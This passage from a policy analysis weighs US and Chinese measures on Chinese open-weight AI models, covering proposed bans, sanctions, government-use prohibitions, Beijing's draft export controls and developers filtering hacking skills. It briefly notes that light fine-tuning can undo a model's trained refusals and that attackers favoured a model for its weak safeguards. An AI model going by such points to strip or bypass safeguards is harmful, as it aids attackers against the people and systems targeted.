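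| China's export controls | Draft, with registration already required | No | Only from running some future models themselves | Foreign ones, if Beijing refuses a licence |
| Removing hacking skills before release | Moonshot and Tencent have done it | Probably not | Some of them | No |
| Keeping the weights private | Alibaba did so with Qwen4-Max | No | It would slow some down | Only from running the model themselves |

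### The ban that Washington considered

The launch of Kimi K3 revived the idea of restricting Chinese open-weight models, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). In 2025 the Commerce Department drafted rules against them, based on its powers over supply chains. The White House considered letting American companies host the models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped both plans.

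In July 2026 the White House chief of staff and the Treasury and Commerce secretaries debated tougher options, including a rule barring American cloud companies from doing business with the Chinese developers. After an outcry from Silicon Valley, they turned to making American models more competitive, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises New York Times reporting. In August the White House completed a voluntary scheme for reviewing advanced models before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the scheme explicitly places no restrictions on open models after release, and that officials were still negotiating separately over Chinese models.

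By November the Trump administration was discussing a much milder measure, which would require companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they use Chinese AI, according to NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*. The plan relies on embarrassment, so it could work only on companies with a reputation to protect.

If Washington had gone ahead in July and banned American companies from using or hosting the models, Amazon and Microsoft would have removed them from their clouds, and Airbnb would have replaced the Qwen model in its customer service agent. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, notes that downloadable weights could make a ban nearly impossible to enforce. An inspector can't easily tell which model is running on a company's private server. Most large companies would probably comply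 anyway, because one disgruntled employee could expose them.

An extortion gang abroad would not have that worry. It could pay DeepSeek directly or use a host in another country. A ban on cloud hosting would inconvenience criminals who rent models or chips from American companies, but it might push them towards hosts that ignore court orders.

The ban would have had the widest effect if it had forced Hugging Face, an American company, to remove the model files. That would have made them harder to download worldwide for a while. But Alibaba runs its own site for sharing models, and anyone with a copy could have uploaded it elsewhere.

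### Sanctions and the Entity List

On 22 July Bessent said he was considering sanctions on Moonshot and adding it to a trade blacklist, AsiaOne reported. The Commerce Department's blacklist is the Entity List. Sellers need a licence to supply a listed company with goods covered by US export rules, and officials refuse applications by default, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*.

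The list therefore restricts what Moonshot can buy but doesn't cover downloads of Kimi K3, which send nothing to Moonshot. Just Security calls it puzzling to use export controls against imports. Axios' sources nevertheless expected a listing to cut off American access to a developer's models in practice, possibly because cautious lawyers often advise banks to avoid a listed company altogether.

Zhipu's experience suggests that putting a developer on the Entity List has limited effect. The Commerce Department added Zhipu in January 2025. Zhipu has since published the weights of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 and offers its models through Amazon's cloud, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

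A listing would also add little to the existing chip rules. The main change for Moonshot would be that officials would by default refuse it the H200 as well as Blackwell chips.

Sanctions could go further, because the Treasury can forbid Americans to deal with a company at all. Their effect on a published model would depend on its licence. Under Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a large American host needs an agreement with the company, which it couldn't lawfully sign if Moonshot were under sanctions. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that requires no such agreement, so sanctions on DeepSeek would be much less of an obstacle to hosting the model.

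Neither threat against Moonshot is known to have led to action. On 23 November the Commerce Department blacklisted a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba and several companies linked to the data-centre operator Megaspeed. The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions* doesn't name Moonshot among them. The dispute was about chips, and Alibaba denies that its subsidiary diverted any.

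Bessent's complaint was about distillation, which American developers can obstruct themselves. In October Anthropic stopped users from editing the record of a conversation to extract Claude's reasoning, and began detecting and banning accounts that collected answers in bulk. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that these measures cut the reasoning outsiders could extract by 90% to 99%. Anthropic acknowledges that it lost revenue and may have disrupted legitimate customers. If its figures are right, such defences would reduce copying before it produces a new model, whereas sanctions come after the copying. But copiers could move to a less protected American service, so Anthropic wants its competitors to adopt similar defences.

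### Keeping the models out of government

Restrictions on governments' own use have advanced further than the proposed bans. The US defence act for 2026 bans government use of certain foreign AI products, such as DeepSeek, according to the research group LawAI. Australia barred DeepSeek's products from federal government systems and devices in February 2025, and the Czech government barred them from public administration that July.

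The Australian and Czech governments worried mainly that officials' data would reach a company that must obey Beijing. That is a good reason to keep DeepSeek's app off civil servants' phones, but a much weaker reason to forbid a ministry to run the weights on its own isolated server.

The No Adversarial AI Act, a bill from June 2025, would keep US federal agencies from using AI developed in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. It had apparently not become law by 1 October 2026, when two members of the House introduced the China FIREWALL Act, which has a similar aim. Zhou explains that the newer bill would also stop agencies from buying software built on the banned models, with limited exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research.

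The Senate's defence bill for 2027 includes a similar ban for the Pentagon. It names ten Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, and also covers models substantially derived from theirs by fine-tuning or distillation. The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July, but a Senate vote to begin debate had failed the week before (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with one that only a Senate committee had approved. The two chambers must agree on a single text before the ban can become law.

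The clause on derived models would be hard to apply. The programming tool Cursor uses a model built on a version of Moonshot's Kimi, and Cotton (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to the Commerce Secretary in July that major defence contractors write Pentagon software with Cursor. Under the Senate's bill, such a contractor could break the rule without dealing with Moonshot. The clause might also cover the many Nvidia Nemotron models built on Qwen, so officials would have to check which models a model was built on before approving it. Officials don't always manage simpler checks. Reuters found in September that a government website was using a Qwen model to search proposed regulations, although the FBI had accused Qwen's developer of copying Anthropic's technology.

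None of these rules would keep a model from the PLA or from hackers, and the people who wrote them mostly don't claim they would. The rules protect the government when it uses the models itself. That is a reasonable aim for weapons software, where a hidden flaw could be disastrous, but a tool for searching public documents needs less protection.

### Beijing's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The proposal would ban exports of six of the AI technologies, including software that writes and disguises malicious code for attacks on critical infrastructure. The other 17 would need a licence, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

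The licensed items include the weights, source code and design of large models that meet any of three tests. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) gives the details needed to apply the tests to Kimi K3.

| Test | Threshold | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used in training | 10^26 operations | Below it, on current estimates. The largest Chinese training runs used about a fifth of that |
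| Size | 2 trillion parameters | Above it, with 2.8 trillion |
| Rank | World's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety | Probably met in July, when K3 led a coding leaderboard |

K3 therefore qualifies by size alone. The Straits Times says the size test applies only to models trained on "important data", a legal category of sensitive information, but the law firms treat training data as a separate test.

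The draft would not affect K3's existing weights, because it exempts AI technology that is already public. It would matter for a successor that Moonshot had not yet published. How Moonshot supplied that model to foreigners would decide whether it needed a licence:

- **Through an API or app.** The draft leaves this out, since the customer gets answers and never receives the weights.
- **As a file for a foreign customer to run.** Moonshot would need a licence, even if it kept the intellectual property.
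- **On Moonshot's own servers abroad.** This also counts as an export, but could qualify for automatic approval.
- **As a lightweight version on a phone or laptop.** The draft leaves this out too, though the ministry hasn't defined "lightweight" precisely.

Publishing a model's weights for everyone would also qualify for automatic approval. A commerce ministry spokesperson said developers could go ahead with such exports once they had registered them (Global Times, *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*). Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute thinks it is still unclear what this means in practice, and that the new paperwork could delay or prevent partnerships with foreign cloud companies (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*).

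Public comments closed on 15 November. The catalogue was apparently not final by 3 December, when the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as proposed. One part has been in force since 16 October. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) says exporters must register any export of the listed technologies beforehand until the ministries finish the catalogue.

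The new system did not stop Moonshot from publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, China's strongest open-weight model, 19 days after that rule took effect. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained K3, so it also passes the size test. The registration rule covers licensing Chinese technology for use abroad, which arguably includes publishing weights under a licence. Moonshot hasn't said whether it registered.

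The spokesperson said the controls were needed because criminals and other non-state groups could misuse the technology. But the draft does not restrict API access, which is a large gap in its defence against hackers, because the attackers in the October campaigns probably used DeepSeek through a hosted service. According to ChinaTalk, no model from DeepSeek or Zhipu had reached two trillion parameters, so the models found in those attacks would be covered only if they were in the top ten of one of the draft's rankings. They might be, because one ranking is based on the number of requests a model receives worldwide, and DeepSeek's models are popular.

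ChinaTalk sees protecting intellectual property as the main purpose of the rules on large models. Developers can avoid the rules by publishing before the catalogue becomes final or by designing a model just under the size limit. Staying under the limit would be awkward for Alibaba, which plans models of five to ten trillion parameters.

The restrictions would give Beijing information about what developers are about to release and a legal basis for refusing to allow it. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke reads the proposal as a signal that Beijing can cut off the supply, though it isn't doing so now. In Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences answers such worries by pointing to the "immediate approval upon filing". But the approval can be withdrawn, which makes it less reassuring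 to companies abroad.

### What developers remove or hold back

Several Chinese developers have begun limiting what they release. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of Hy4 before publishing it in November, and Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max. Bloomberg's Ding and Anderson link these limits to the draft export ban on attack tools.

The draft can't explain all of these decisions. Zhipu reviewed GLM-5.3's security and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights in August, two months before the draft. Moonshot began selling K3.1 Pro only a week after the draft appeared, so it had presumably decided much earlier what to leave out of the training data. Alibaba may simply want customers to pay for its best model.

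Whether someone can restore a missing ability depends on how the developer removed it. If the model has the skill but was trained to refuse, a little fine-tuning can undo the refusal, as it can with other safeguards. If the developer left the material out of the training data, there is less to recover, and an attacker would have to supply suitable examples and train the model on them, which takes more expertise and computing. Training a model as large as K3.1 Pro takes even more memory than running it. A small criminal gang would probably use another model instead, but an intelligence agency could do the work.

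The filtering also left K3.1 Pro with most of its hacking ability, by Moonshot's own measure, probably because much of hacking is ordinary programming. Someone who can read unfamiliar code and work out why it crashes already has many of the skills needed to attack it. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that leaving out such material was "a good balance between cost and effectiveness" but could not remove all risk.

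The PLA may not have to restore what filtering removed from K3.1 Pro. Moonshot compared the model with an unfiltered version, and a military unit with enough influence could ask for that version.

Keeping the weights private does more to hinder criminals, but only if the developer monitors its service. The hackers TeamT5 described preferred DeepSeek partly for its weak safeguards, and a closed DeepSeek model with the same safeguards would hinder them little.

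Zhipu's warnings gave organisations a chance to repair flaws before attackers could download the model. The warnings protect only organisations that acted in time, and only against the flaws Zhipu found, but they place almost no burden on legitimate users.

### What a ban would cost

If the United States banned Chinese models, American companies would lose their cheapest capable models. NDTV reported that the three most used models on OpenRouter in October were Chinese. Some customers of the Chinese models would move to American open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection AI's Beam. Others would move to OpenAI and Anthropic, which would benefit because they could then charge more.

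Security researchers would lose access too, unless the ban exempted them. DePue's chip study and CrowdStrike's tests of R1 depended on published weights. American officials have relied on this kind of work to argue that Chinese models are risky. The China FIREWALL Act's exception for security research would help federal agencies, but a general ban would need an exemption that also covered universities and small companies. Even with that exemption, a student might give up on a project that required a lawyer.

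The copies already in circulation make these drawbacks harder to justify. After a ban in December 2026, a hospital that uses Kimi K3 to check its own software for flaws might have to switch to a weaker American model, while a hacker could keep using the copy already on their server.

### Whether a ban could reduce dependence

The best argument for restricting ordinary businesses' use of Chinese models is that they would become dependent on them. This argument holds even though a ban wouldn't stop the PLA or criminals from using the models. Cotton wants to bar all federal contractors from using Chinese models, which he says would send "an unmistakable demand signal for American alternatives". If thousands of companies had to buy from American suppliers, Reflection AI would have more reason to build a better successor to Beam.

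Beijing's draft strengthens his case. Before October, Chinese developers decided what to publish unless the government stepped in. Once the catalogue takes effect, the state will have a standing procedure for approving the release of the most capable models. A company that plans around the next version of Kimi will then depend on state approval as well as on Moonshot.

Cotton probably overstates how dependent American companies are on Chinese models. He writes that nearly 80% of American start-ups build on them, but that figure is close to Martin Casado's estimate for a much smaller group, the start-ups already using open weights. Many companies could also wait for a better American model at little risk, because the models they have downloaded will keep working if the supply stops.

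An American ban would not by itself help Japan or Singapore, whose national AI programmes already build on Chinese weights. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to found an AI cooperation organisation in Shanghai, and Homeland Security Newswire observes that an institution able to spread Chinese models could also ration them. Countries that rely on Chinese models will switch if they can get something better or cheaper, so a US ban would help them only if it led to such a model.

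A purchasing rule for federal contractors would create some of the demand Cotton wants and leave everyone else free to choose. Washington could also require operators of power grids and hospitals to show that they can switch models within a few months. That would protect them if Beijing refused an export licence or if Washington again forced an American developer to withdraw a model, as it did with Anthropic in June.
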